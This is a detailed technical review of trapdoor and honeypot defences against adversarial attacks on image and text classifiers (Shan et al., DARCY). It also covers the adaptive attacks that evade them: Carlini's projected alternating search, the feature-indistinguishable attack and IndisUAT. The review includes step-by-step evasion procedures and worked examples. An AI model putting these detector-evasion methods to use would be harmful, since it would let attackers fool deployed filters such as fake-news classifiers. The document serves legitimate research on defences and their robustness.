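An attacker who knows about the trapdoors could try to get rid of them, craft adversarial images on the cleaned classifier, and use those images against the real one. Shan and colleagues tried several versions of this:

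- A skilled attacker prunes neurons that seem redundant, a standard way to remove backdoors. The classifier's ordinary accuracy fell by more than 32%, and fewer than 5% of the resulting attacks worked on the original.
- A skilled attacker trains a surrogate on the classifier's answers. The surrogate picked up the trapdoors along with everything else, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks at an FPR of 5%.
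- An oracle attacker retrains the classifier to ignore the known trapdoor. This worked, in that the trapdoor's success rate fell from 99% to about 2%, and the traffic-sign detector caught only 7% of the attacks from the cleaned copy. But at most 6.7% of such attacks fooled the real classifier.
- An oracle attacker somehow obtains the original classifier from before the defender planted anything. At most 3% of the attacks transferred.

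The last result surprised Shan and colleagues, who concluded that planting a trapdoor changes a classifier enough to stop attacks from transferring. They may be right, but attacks that aim for one particular wrong label often transfer poorly even between two ordinary classifiers. Testing transfer between two separately trained clean classifiers would have shown how much the trapdoor contributed.

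These tests provide little evidence about an attacker with full access, who can search on the trapdoored classifier itself instead of a substitute and steer the search away from the signature.

### Steering away from the signature

After a leading security conference had accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the 2017 tests of ten detectors, offered to test the defence, and Shan and colleagues shared their code. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, first tried the simplest adaptive attack. It looks for a change δ to the image that makes

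ℓ( y, F(x + δ) ) − λ · cos( g(x + δ), S_Δ )

as large as possible, while changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. The first term rewards fooling the classifier and the second rewards features unlike the signature. (The weight λ here has nothing to do with the one in the defender's training loss.)

This reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against their own strongest adaptive attack, which could make changes more than six times as large. That attack used the same formula, and Carlini couldn't explain why it had failed. The choice of λ may be part of the reason, because in Carlini's tests 5 was too small, 8 worked, and 10 was too large. An attacker who tried only a few widely spaced values could easily have missed the ones that work.

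Even a good λ has a drawback, because the search may spend much of its allowed change on a goal it has already reached. It might push an image far past the class boundary while the features still resemble the trapdoor, or remove every trace of the trapdoor from an image that the classifier still labels correctly. Carlini therefore replaced the weighted sum with two kinds of step:

1. If the classifier still gives the correct label, change the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
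2. If the label is already wrong, change the image in the direction that lowers its similarity to the signature.
3. After each step, bring any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit.

The direction that fools the classifier is often the one that makes the image look like the trapdoor, because the defender trained the classifier that way. Steps toward fooling the classifier and steps that reduce the similarity to the trapdoor then undo each other. To prevent this, Carlini removed from each step toward fooling the classifier the part that would increase the similarity.

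With this change the AUC fell to 0.02, and at an FPR of 10% the detector caught none of the attacks.

Carlini (2020) broke the defense in two and a half hours and published every keystroke in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*. Writing a standard attack and checking that it matched the published results took about the first 44 minutes. The AUC fell to 0.40 after 72 minutes, 0.25 after 116 and 0.017 after 142.

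### The projection and its misprints

Removing one direction from a step is called projection, and the formula that Carlini printed for it is wrong. Let g_x be the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_d the gradient of the similarity to the signature. The printed step is

g_x − g_d · (g_d · g_x) / ( ‖g_d‖ ‖g_x‖ )

A true projection divides by the squared length of the detector's gradient:

g_x − g_d · (g_d · g_x) / ‖g_d‖²

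For example, an image might have two pixels, with g_x = (3, 1) and g_d = (2, 0). Brightening either pixel helps fool the classifier, and the first helps three times as much. But brightening the first pixel also makes the image look more like the trapdoor, and brightening the second doesn't, so the attacker should change only the second.

The correct formula gives this answer. The dot product of the two gradients is 6 and the squared length of g_d is 4, so the step is (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). The printed formula instead divides 6 by 2 × √10, or 6.32, and gives (3, 1) − 0.95 × (2, 0) = (1.10, 1), which leaves more than a third of the unwanted change to the first pixel. The printed formula is correct only when the two gradients have the same length or are at right angles. When g_d is longer, the printed formula subtracts too much.

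Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, developed the method further in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). They state that the step should be at right angles to the detector's gradient, which settles what Carlini intended. However, their formula has a different error. It subtracts the projection of the detector's gradient onto the classifier's, instead of the projection of the classifier's gradient onto the detector's. Read literally, the formula shortens the step without changing its direction.

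| Formula | Step | Effect on similarity (step · g_d) |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | (3, 1) | 6 |
| As Carlini printed it | (1.10, 1) | 2.2 |
| As Bryniarski and colleagues printed it | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.4 |
| True projection | (0, 1) | 0 |

Anyone who reimplements the attack from either paper should use the last line. The misprints are no reason to doubt the results, because an attack's success depends on the images it produces, not on how the attacker found them. Carlini ran the images from an early version of the attack through a clean copy of the defence. Bryniarski and colleagues sent their images to Shan's team, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector.

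### Attacking without the signature

These attacks use the exact signature, and Shan and colleagues had also claimed protection against attackers who don't have it. Carlini pointed out that the defence itself gives such attackers a way to estimate it. If ordinary attacks on a trapdoored classifier produce features like the signature, then someone with the classifier can run an ordinary attack A on many images and average the results:

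S̃ = E[ g(A(x)) ]

The attacker then uses S̃ in place of the real signature. The defender can't easily avoid this, because the detector only works if attacks resemble the trapdoor, and when they do, their average reveals the signature. Shan and colleagues had planned to reset the trapdoor and the detector if an attacker obtained them. But a new trapdoor requires a newly trained classifier, and an attacker who can read its parameters can repeat the estimate.

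Carlini also argued more generally that if an attacker can find two adversarial versions of the same image whose features are perpendicular, and picks one at random, no detector of this kind could catch more than half of the attacks. This is only true if the threshold is above about 0.71. A signature exactly halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both, so a detector with a lower threshold could flag both images. A defender with two trapdoors for the class might also catch both by matching one image to each trapdoor.

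### Random samples of neurons

Shan and colleagues included Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and tried two countermeasures. One was to plant several trapdoors for each class. The other was to compare the signature and the image on only a random sample of the hidden features, and to change the sample often. In earlier tests on traffic signs, about 900 neurons drawn at random from the later layers were enough to catch more than 96% of ordinary attacks.

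Sampling can catch an attacker who hides the resemblance to the signature by changing a few features a great deal. Suppose the signature has 100 features, all equal to 1, and an attacked image matches it exactly except for one feature, which the attacker has raised to 30. That feature lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.41, and the image passes. But a random sample of five features excludes it 95% of the time, and the similarity on the sampled features is then exactly 1.

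On handwritten digits, the oracle attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original detector and about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the features. Extra trapdoors made little difference, partly because the attacker knew how many there were. Shan and colleagues also tested an attacker who had to estimate the signatures by clustering the features of ordinary attacks, looking for one cluster per trapdoor. The detector caught somewhat more of these attacks because the estimates were imperfect, and sampling features while using several trapdoors brought their success rate below 40%.

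A defence that lets through two attacks in five is still weak, and these tests probably overstate its strength. The attacker tried to reduce the similarity over all the features, and Shan and colleagues describe no attempt to adapt to the sampling. The obvious adaptation is to reduce the average similarity over many random samples, which would force the attack to spread its changes across the whole vector. Carlini and Wagner beat a randomised detector in much this way in 2017. Each figure also comes from only ten attacks on each of five classifiers, so it could easily be off by ten points. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and said they had run out of time. Carlini didn't test the amended defence and left open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

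### A wider test of the same attack

In their 2021 study, Bryniarski and colleagues ran the alternating attack, with and without the projection, on trapdoors and three other image detectors that nobody had yet broken. Their task was harder than Carlini's because each image had to get a particular wrong label, chosen at random, rather than any wrong label.

They measured the share of attacks that both produced this label and passed the detector at a given false positive rate (FPR). The table gives the result for the better of the two versions in each case. The small limit allows each pixel to change by up to about 2.5 brightness levels, and the usual limit allows up to 8.

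| Detector | Success reported by its makers | Small limit, 5% FPR | Usual limit, 5% FPR | Usual limit, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| A second network that reads hidden features | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Comparison with a second, transformed classifier | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

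Trapdoors did no better than the other defences, and at the small limit they did worst. The last column describes an impractical detector that rejects half of all ordinary images. Even then, 92% of the attacks on the trapdoored classifier succeeded. The study's text puts this figure above 99.9%, which doesn't match its table. The result for the detector based on neighbouring pixels is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild that defence with a simpler final stage.

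The projection was not essential. Without it, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of images against trapdoors at the small limit and a 5% FPR. Against the second network, the attack succeeded more often without the projection (83%) than with it (37%). The projection mattered more against a very strict trapdoor detector, raising the success rate from about 51% to 93% at an FPR of 50%. Alternating between the two goals seems to have been enough to defeat the defence at any threshold an operator might choose.

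It is less clear whether this broke the amended defence. Bryniarski and colleagues describe random sampling of neurons as part of the method, and they used code and a trained classifier from Shan's team. But they don't say what share of the neurons the detector sampled, or whether sampling was switched on during the attack. They did test the detector against a naive attack, a single gradient step, and it had an AUC of 0.994, so the later failure wasn't due to a faulty copy.

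Not every account of the defence includes these results. The 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues describes trapdoors as accurately detecting PGD, BPDA and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Its entry mentions "significant results" on robustness to adaptive attacks, but not that such attacks had broken the basic version.

### Matching the features of ordinary images

Carlini's attack makes images much less similar to the signature than ordinary images are, which is why the AUC is 0.02. In the two-feature example, the attack might end at (0, 9), which has a similarity of 0.32, while real stop signs are around 0.65. A defender could add a second threshold to flag images with unusually low similarity. An attacker could respond by stopping earlier, once the similarity looks normal, but would need to know the usual range for ordinary images.

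He, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, took ordinary images as the goal from the start. Their attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker sends adversarial images to the protected system and keeps the ones that it flags. In the second, the attacker searches for a new adversarial image with three properties:

- Its hidden features are close to the average features of ordinary images in the target class.
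- Its features are far from those of the images that the system flagged.
- Its features stay within the range that ordinary images of the target class occupy.

In the example, this attack would move the yield sign to around (2, 5), where the real stop signs are. The flagged images show the attacker which region to avoid, so the attacker doesn't need to know the signature, the trapdoor or the number of trapdoors. The third condition rules out points like (0, 9), which are far from the trapdoor but also far from any real stop sign.

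He and colleagues call this a black-box attack. The label must apply only to the detector, because the attacker has to compute the classifier's hidden features to match them. The attacker also needs some ordinary images of the target class, which are easy to find for traffic signs or common objects. The first phase is the riskiest for the attacker because it works by setting off alarms, and an operator who tracks repeated alarms from one source might notice it.

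He and colleagues report that the attack got past several configurations and variants of the trapdoor defence. It should also work against random sampling. Sampling catches images that still resemble the trapdoor in most of their features, but an image that matches real stop signs across the whole vector also matches them in any sample of it. For the same reason, the number of trapdoors should matter little, as long as ordinary images don't resemble any of them. If the defender lowered the threshold enough to flag the attack image, the detector would also flag real stop signs.

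To match such features in a text classifier, an attacker must choose whole words, which is harder than adjusting pixels. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) still describes a trigger search with the same aim.

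## DARCY: trapdoor words planted in text classifiers

An image trapdoor can be a faint patch of noise, but a trapdoor for a text classifier has to consist of real words. Le and colleagues built their defence, DARCY, around a search for suitable words. The name is a loose acronym of "defending universal trigger's attack with honeypot". In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy set up to attract intruders.

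In DARCY's running example, the defender wants to catch attackers who push negative reviews toward "positive". The defender picks the words "queen gambit", adds them to some negative training reviews, and relabels those reviews as positive. The classifier then learns to treat "queen gambit" as a strong sign of a positive review. An attacker who searches for a trigger should find that these words, or similar ones, lower the loss more than almost any others. A second network flags a text when its hidden features in the classifier look like those of a text containing the trapdoor words.

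### Choosing the words

A good trapdoor should suit the class it protects. "Awful" would be a poor choice for "positive", because the classifier would have to learn that the word is a good sign in some reviews and a bad one in others. Le and colleagues call this requirement fidelity. To measure it for a word w and a class L, the defender adds w to texts from the other classes and checks how much their hidden features still resemble the averages of those classes:

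fidelity loss = Σ_x Σ_{L′≠L} cos( F*(w ⊕ x), C_{L′} )

Here x runs over the training texts that don't belong to L, w ⊕ x is x with the word w added, F* gives the hidden features, and C_{L′} is the average feature vector of class L′. A lower loss is better.

Suppose a classifier has two hidden features and the average negative review is at (4, 1). Adding "queen" to negative reviews moves their average to (1, 3), adding "table" moves it to (3, 2), and adding "awful" moves it to (5, 1). The cosine similarities to (4, 1) are 0.54, 0.94 and almost 1, so "queen" is the best trapdoor because it has the lowest similarity. It is also the best trigger of the three, or close to it, since it moves negative reviews furthest from where they normally lie. The defender therefore roughly repeats the attacker's search, then makes whatever weakness it finds worse.

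Le and colleagues also wanted several trapdoors per class, in case an attacker noticed one and avoided it. This creates a new problem. If "queen" protected "positive" and "king" protected "negative", the classifier would have to give opposite answers to two words with similar embeddings. They therefore set limits on the distance d between the embeddings e of any two trapdoor words:

- d(e_w, e_v) ≤ α if w and v protect the same class
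- d(e_w, e_v) ≥ β if they protect different classes

In practice they chose the limits by counting neighbours, and found that each limit should cover at least 3,000 words. The full search runs as follows:

1. Train the classifier for a single pass over the data. It then has rough class boundaries but can still learn new associations easily.
2. Compute the average hidden features of each class.
3. For one class, collect the words that satisfy both distance limits and draw 300 of them at random.
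4. Keep the word with the lowest fidelity loss.
5. Do the same for the other classes, and repeat until every class has K trapdoors.

The search is greedy, so it never revisits a choice. Finding five trapdoors per class took 14 seconds on MR and 96 seconds on AG News, and the time grows in proportion to the number of trapdoors and classes.

This search produced odd words. On MR, the trapdoors for "positive" were "reactive" and "utilizing", and those for "negative" were "cherry" and "time-vaulting". On SST, the "positive" trapdoors included "hard-to-swallow", "as-nasty" and "overmanipulative", while the "negative" ones included "well-made". Under the fidelity requirement, these SST words should have the opposite labels. Perhaps the two columns of the published table are swapped, or the search didn't work as intended.

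The published pseudocode contains a possible cause. It starts with a best score of 0 and switches to another word only if that word's score is no higher. If the cosine similarities between hidden features are all positive, as they often are, the search would return the first of its 300 random words. The code that produced the results may not have had this fault, since greedy and random selection performed differently in the experiments. With random trapdoors, the recurrent network sometimes failed to learn its ordinary task on MR and SJ when the training data contained many trapdoored texts.

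### Planting and detecting

The defender next trains the classifier to minimise

L(ordinary texts) + γ · L(trapdoored texts)

where L is the usual negative-log loss and γ sets how much the trapdoors count. Only a share ε of the texts from other classes receives the trapdoor. MR has about 4,300 negative training reviews, so with ε at 0.1 about 430 of them would appear a second time with "queen gambit" added and the label "positive".

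The detector G takes the classifier's hidden features and returns a probability that the text contains a trigger. It learns from ordinary texts x and trapdoored texts x′ by minimising

Σ [ −log(1 − G(x)) − log G(x′) ]

(The paper prints the two terms with x and x′ exchanged, which would teach the detector to give its high scores to ordinary texts.)

Le and colleagues chose not to simply block any text that contains "queen gambit", because the attacker's search may end at a neighbour of the trapdoor. A trigger like "king gambit" could have nearly the same effect on the hidden features, but a string match would miss it. String matching would also flag honest reviews that contain a trapdoor word such as "well-made". The detector can make that mistake too, but the features it uses also reflect the rest of the review. Planting too many trapdoored texts can make the detector miss neighbours as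 well, because it memorises the exact words. This tended to happen with ε at 1, and values up to 0.15 worked better.

Shan and colleagues used random patterns as image trapdoors and compared each image with a stored signature by cosine similarity, which requires a separate threshold for every trapdoor. DARCY needs only one detector network for all its trapdoors, and training it took between 2 and 69 seconds. The network can also learn which features matter, whereas cosine similarity treats them all alike. But in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded detector designs including a second network that takes a classifier's inner layers as input.

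Like any backdoor, a trapdoor makes the classifier easier to fool for anyone who learns the words, so the protection depends entirely on the detector. Le and colleagues also mention the risk that the search might pick words that reflect social biases in the data. If the name of a nationality became a trapdoor for "negative", the classifier would learn to mark down reviews that mention it.

### Six kinds of attacker

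The experiments covered a recurrent network, a CNN of Kim's type and BERT on the four datasets. Results are averages over at least three runs. Each attack started from random words such as "gem queen shoe" instead of "the the the". The table shows what each attacker knows and does.

| Attacker | Can read the classifier | Knows that trapdoors exist | Has the detector | Skips the best candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
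| Novice | Yes | No | No | No |
| Advanced | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adaptive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Advanced adaptive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Black-box | No | No | No | No |

An easy way to avoid trapdoors is to skip the best candidate words, since they may have been planted. An advanced attacker ignores the top 20 words at each step of the search and chooses from the rest.

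The next table gives the range of AUCs across the four datasets for the novice and advanced attackers.

| Classifier | Novice, 1 trapdoor | Novice, 5 trapdoors | Advanced, 1 trapdoor | Advanced, 5 trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.97–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.54–0.75 | 0.92–0.95 |
| CNN | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.59–0.83 | 0.83–0.94 |
| BERT | 0.89–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.50–0.74 | 0.92–1.00 |

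Against a novice attacker, even one trapdoor per class is nearly always enough. The paper's text slightly overstates this result, reporting an AUC of 99% in most cases and an average FPR below 1%. In the detailed results, seven of the twelve tests with five trapdoors reached that AUC, and the FPR averaged 3.1% with five trapdoors and 2.3% with one. At 3.1%, only about one alarm in 32 would be real in the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs. Three of the AUCs for BERT are also listed as 1.00, although the detector flagged between 1.6% and 6.2% of ordinary texts in those tests. The AUC formula for yes-or-no detectors, which fits the scores for the other two networks, would put these three between 0.97 and 0.99.

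Adding trapdoors barely changed the classifier's performance on ordinary text. Le and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. They report an average gain of 0.34%, but their table seems to show losses of about 0.9 points with one trapdoor and 0.4 points with five.

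A defender needs several trapdoors against the advanced attacker. When there was only one per class, the attacker got past the trapdoor and its neighbours by skipping 20 words. On SST, the detector for BERT then flagged 1.6% of the attacks and 1.6% of the ordinary texts, so it was no better than guessing. With five trapdoors, the AUC stayed above 0.9 in eleven of the twelve tests. The exception was the CNN on SST, where the detector missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

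It is unclear how dangerous these attacks were, because a trigger that avoids the 20 best candidates is usually weaker. Le and colleagues report the detection rates but not the classifier's accuracy under the advanced attack. If many of the undetected texts failed to change the prediction, one trapdoor protects better than the table suggests.

### Attackers who build their own detector

The adaptive attacker makes up for the missing detector as follows:

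1. Run the trigger search ten times on the protected classifier, from different starting words.
2. Treat the resulting triggers as guesses at the trapdoors, and add them to ordinary texts.
3. Train a surrogate detector to tell these texts from unaltered ones.
4. Search for a new trigger that fools the classifier and that the surrogate doesn't flag.

With one trapdoor per class, this attack reduced DARCY's TPR to nearly zero, because the ten searches reveal the only trapdoor, the surrogate learns to recognise it, and the final search avoids it. With five trapdoors the TPR was about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it was above 98%.

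Running more than ten searches hardly helped the attacker. Le and colleagues explain that the search usually ends at the same few trapdoors wherever it starts, so the attacker never finds the others. They contrast this with images, where attackers could uncover the trapdoors after several attempts, but say that the text result should be checked on other models and datasets. The result depends heavily on how repetitive this attacker was. An attacker who excluded each discovered word and its neighbours from the next search would probably uncover more trapdoors, but the paper describes no such test.

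The advanced adaptive attacker, which trains a surrogate and also skips the best candidates, comes closer to evading DARCY. With five trapdoors or fewer, skipping ten candidates instead of one lowered the TPR by as much as 20%. With 15 trapdoors, skipping more candidates no longer made a difference. Le and colleagues then let the attacker skip up to 30 of the 40 candidates at each search step, and found that 30 trapdoors per class were enough to withstand this too, with the CNN needing the extra trapdoors most. AG News has four classes, so it would need 120 trapdoor words, and Le and colleagues expected additional trapdoors to reduce ordinary accuracy to some extent.

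An attacker might try to remove the trapdoors by pruning, which means deleting the classifier's smallest weights. Le and colleagues deleted up to half of the CNN's weights. On three of the four datasets, the detector still had an average AUC of 0.93, and the classifier's F1 score on AG News fell to 12%. But on SST, pruning half the weights lowered the AUC to 0.50, while the classifier's F1 score fell only from about 79% to 67%. Pruning therefore removed the trapdoors' effect on one dataset, and an attacker might accept that drop in F1 for a surrogate. These results don't show whether triggers from the pruned copy would still fool the original classifier.

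### Attackers who can't see the classifier

DARCY can detect a black-box attacker's triggers only if the attacker's surrogate classifier has also learned the trapdoors. The table gives results for the CNN with greedily chosen trapdoors, alongside the lower of the two AUCs against a novice attacker.

| Dataset | Accuracy under black-box attack | AUC, black-box | AUC, novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 4.6% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
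| SJ | 0.3% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| SST | 19.8% | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| AG News | 55.9% | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Le and colleagues conclude that the trapdoors transfer "to some degree" on every dataset except SST. More worryingly, the black-box attacker was harder to detect than the novice on every dataset, despite having less access, and on MR and SJ the triggers still destroyed the classifier's accuracy. The surrogate presumably learned the classifier's natural weaknesses better than its planted ones, because ordinary texts rarely contain words like "time-vaulting" and so give little information about how the classifier treats them. This would also make black-box access, the kind most outsiders have, the easiest route for an attacker who has never heard of DARCY. In the corresponding image test, the surrogate did learn the trapdoors.

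### The attacker who has the detector

The oracle attacker needs only a small change to the usual search. When the search tests candidate words, the attacker also runs the detector on the resulting texts and favours words that leave those texts unflagged.

Detection fell sharply however many trapdoors Le and colleagues planted. Going from one to five reduced the damage somewhat for the CNN but did not solve the problem, although adding trapdoors had worked against every other attacker who could read the classifier. They acknowledge this and conclude that access to the detector is the key to defeating defences of this kind. In their abstract, they mention only that DARCY is robust to attackers with "varying levels of knowledge and skills".

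Given this result, the trapdoored classifiers evidently still had working triggers that the detector couldn't recognise. The adaptive attackers failed because their surrogates were too poor a guide to those triggers, and a better surrogate might have been enough. Planted trapdoors are easier to find than the classifier's remaining weaknesses, but they don't remove those weaknesses.

DARCY therefore assumes that an attacker can obtain the classifier but not the detector. This is realistic if a company adapts a public model and keeps the detector on its own servers. It is much less realistic if the attacker is an insider or has broken into those servers, because the detector must run alongside the classifier and needs its hidden features for every text.

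### Other detectors against the same triggers

Le and colleagues tested five other detectors on the novice's triggers. Their results are some of the only direct evidence on how well general-purpose detectors detect triggers. The table shows the range of AUCs across the four datasets.

| Detector | Recurrent network | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.34–0.51 | 0.67–0.86 | 0.21–0.38 |
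| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Recogniser of misspelled words | 0.53–0.55 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.58–0.82 | 0.51–0.75 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Network trained on the defender's own attacks | 0.67–0.99 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.83–1.00 |

LID had been one of the strongest detectors for images, at least against weak attacks, but here it was close to guessing for the recurrent network and BERT. The misspelling recogniser did badly everywhere, as expected, since most trigger words are spelled correctly. Uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.86 for the CNN on SST but did worse than guessing for BERT, so a defender who had tested it only on the first could easily have adopted it for the second.

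The last row shows DARCY's main competitor. The defender runs the trigger search on the classifier several times and trains a network to recognise the triggers it finds, without planting any trapdoors. This method beat five-trapdoor DARCY in two of the twelve tests against the novice attacker, including BERT on AG News (an AUC of 0.998 against 0.976). Against the advanced attacker, it beat one-trapdoor DARCY in nine of the twelve tests.

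Its weakness is that the defender may not find the same triggers as the attacker. It did worst on SST, which according to Le and colleagues contains many more accidental word associations than a few searches can cover. When the attacker skipped the 20 best candidates, its AUC for the CNN fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, while DARCY with five trapdoors stayed between 0.83 and 0.94. Trapdoors therefore seem to help, but much of DARCY's success against novices probably comes simply from training a detector on trigger-like texts.

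### A fake-news classifier

To test a more practical case, Le and colleagues trained a CNN on more than 4,000 news articles to tell real news from fake. It was right 75% of the time, but adding a single three-token trigger to the end of an article lowered its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. An attacker could use this to get false stories past a filter or have genuine ones removed.

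They also tested whether the trigger made articles less readable. On a crowdsourcing site, 78 people spent at least a minute on an article and rated its readability from 1 to 10. With the trigger, the average rating rose from 7.5 to 7.8 for 50-word articles, fell from 8.2 to 7.5 at 100 words, stayed at 7.4 at 250, and fell from 7.4 to 7.0 at 500. The Gunning Fog index, a standard readability formula, changed by one point at most, but it depends only on sentence length and long words, so adding any three words would barely change it.

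These ratings show that the trigger didn't make articles much harder to read, but they don't show whether readers noticed it, which is what matters if people review the articles. Three words are also easier to overlook at the end of a 500-word article than at the start of a 19-word film review, so the news setting favours the attacker.

With three trapdoors, DARCY caught up to 99% of the attacks, and the defender didn't have to assume that the trigger would come at the end of the text. But Le and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test, so we can't tell whether the detector would raise too many false alarms for a news site to use it.

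### Later tests and rivals

A practical drawback of DARCY is that it requires retraining the classifier. *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that avoids this. The detector removes each token in turn, runs the classifier on the remaining text, and uses the gradient of the loss to score the removed token. Trigger words tend to score much lower than ordinary ones, so the detector flags a text if its highest and lowest scores differ by more than a threshold of 1.2. In one attacked review, the trigger word "ransacked" scored 1.9 and the ordinary word "by" scored 7.1, a difference of 5.2.

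Chen and colleagues report that their detector clearly outperforms the others overall, including DARCY. But the figures they list for DARCY are for the advanced attacker, while those for the other detectors are for the novice. Their own triggers came from the ordinary search, so the novice results are the fairer comparison. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR. The DARCY figures are for a recurrent network with five trapdoors per class.

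| Detector and attack | SST | MR | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores, ordinary triggers | 99.5% / 28.6% | 96.2% / 16.8% | 99.6% / 6.8% |
| DARCY, advanced attacker | 89.4% / 3.2% | 87.6% / 2.9% | 99.8% / 9.3% |
| DARCY, novice attacker | 100.0% / 0.8% | 99.5% / 1.0% | 99.8% / 6.8% |

In this comparison, DARCY does far better than the newer detector on the two sets of short reviews and about equally well on news. An additional check roughly halved the newer detector's false alarms on short texts, but it would still do worse than DARCY there. The two studies used different recurrent networks, so small differences mean little. The newer detector has the advantage that a defender can add it to an existing classifier, and it also caught between 87% and 94% of several word-level attacks on AG News. Chen and colleagues report no test against an attacker who tries to keep the scores even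 across tokens.

*Setting the Trap* (2023) describes a honeypot defence for pretrained language models against attackers who poison the training data to plant a backdoor. The defence kept the success rate of four backdoor attacks below 30% with little loss of ordinary accuracy. These results are little evidence of how well DARCY works, because DARCY defends against a different kind of attack.

*Bypassing DARCY Defense* contains the most direct retest of DARCY, running ordinary triggers against it before trying a new attack. The detector caught between 85% and 100% of them, but its false positive rate ranged from 1.6% to 41.3% over twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. The average rate was about 16%, roughly five times that in the original experiments with five trapdoors. Different settings, such as the number of trapdoors, may explain part of the gap.

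In the same study, DARCY's AUC was 0.50 in almost every test against three word-replacement attacks. This fits the design, because an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms in one text at a time is unlikely to pick a planted word like "time-vaulting". The individual rates need some caution, because the FPR for BERT on MR is 13% in the trigger test and 99% in the word-replacement tests. A detector's false alarms on ordinary texts shouldn't depend on the attack being tested.

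## IndisUAT: triggers built to pass DARCY's detector

*Bypassing DARCY Defense* used its retest of DARCY as the baseline for a new attack, IndisUAT. Zuquan Peng and three colleagues designed the attack, and its name combines "indistinguishable" with the initials of "universal adversarial trigger". IndisUAT runs the usual trigger search but discards any trigger that noticeably changes the output of DARCY's detector. The idea comes from He and colleagues' attack on image trapdoors, which gave attacked images the features of ordinary ones.

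In a sample run on the MR film reviews, which Le and colleagues published with DARCY's code, DARCY planted "unfunny" and "soulless" for one class and "bourne" and "masterful" for the other. The ordinary search then found the triggers "soulless accumulate" and "masterful masterful". These cut accuracy on the attacked reviews to almost zero, but each contained a planted word, and the detector's AUC was 0.97 for one and 0.98 for the other. To evade DARCY, an attacker can accept a weaker trigger that still changes the prediction, but needs a way to tell which triggers the detector will miss.

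### The search, step by step

Peng and colleagues get this information from the detector itself. Their two pieces of pseudocode amount to the following procedure:

1. Choose a target class and collect ordinary texts from the other classes.
2. Run DARCY's detector on these texts and record its outputs.
3. Start from "the the the" and use the classifier's gradient to propose replacement words, as in the 2019 search.
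4. Add each candidate trigger to a batch of texts. Run the classifier to get its loss, and run the detector to get its new outputs.
5. Discard the trigger if the cosine similarity between the detector's outputs with and without it is below a threshold τ.
6. Keep the trigger with the highest loss among those that remain, and repeat with further batches.

The loss must be the one for the correct label, so that a higher value means a stronger attack. (The pseudocode calls it the loss for the target prediction, but raising that would push texts away from the target class.)

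Suppose the search has four candidates:

| Trigger | Classifier loss | Similarity of detector outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 0.35 |
| B | 3.2 | 0.86 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.97 |

The ordinary search would choose A, but with τ at 0.8, IndisUAT rejects A and chooses B. B's loss of 3.2 means the classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 4%, so B still flips a typical text. Raising τ to 0.9 would leave only D, the weakest of the four. The threshold therefore sets how much strength the attacker gives up to stay hidden. Peng and colleagues used 0.8 in their experiments and recommend a value close to 1 when DARCY has more than ten trapdoors, because they found that the detector is far more sensitive with that many.

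In the printed pseudocode, the threshold applies only from the second word of the trigger onward, so a one-word trigger would never be checked against it. This may not have affected the main experiments, which used three-word triggers.

### An objective that contradicts the method

The paper also states the choice of trigger as an optimisation problem. If D is the detector's output, x a text and x′ the same text with the trigger, the attacker looks for

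min cos( D(x′), D(x) ) and max L(x′), subject to cos( D(x′), D(x) ) ≥ τ

The first part of the formula minimises the similarity, although the method depends on keeping it high. Peng and colleagues expect a trigger that changes the detector's output more to be both stronger and easier to detect, and they use the threshold to balance the two. But the loss already measures the strength of the attack, so there is little reason to increase the risk of detection by using low similarity as a proxy for strength. In the example, the first part favours C and the second favours B, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose between them.

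The appendix describes the objective as the opposite, a search for texts whose detector output is very similar to that of the originals. The pseudocode avoids this conflict because it only applies the similarity threshold and then takes the highest loss, without ever minimising the similarity. The pseudocode is therefore the version to follow when rebuilding the attack.

### What the cosine similarity compares

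It is harder to tell which numbers go into the cosine. The paper defines DARCY's detector as a network that returns one probability per text, and its illustration of the attack also shows a single probability that the text is adversarial. The cosine of two positive single numbers is always 1, so the comparison must use longer vectors. The most literal reading is that the attacker puts the detector's outputs for a whole batch of texts into a list and compares two such lists.

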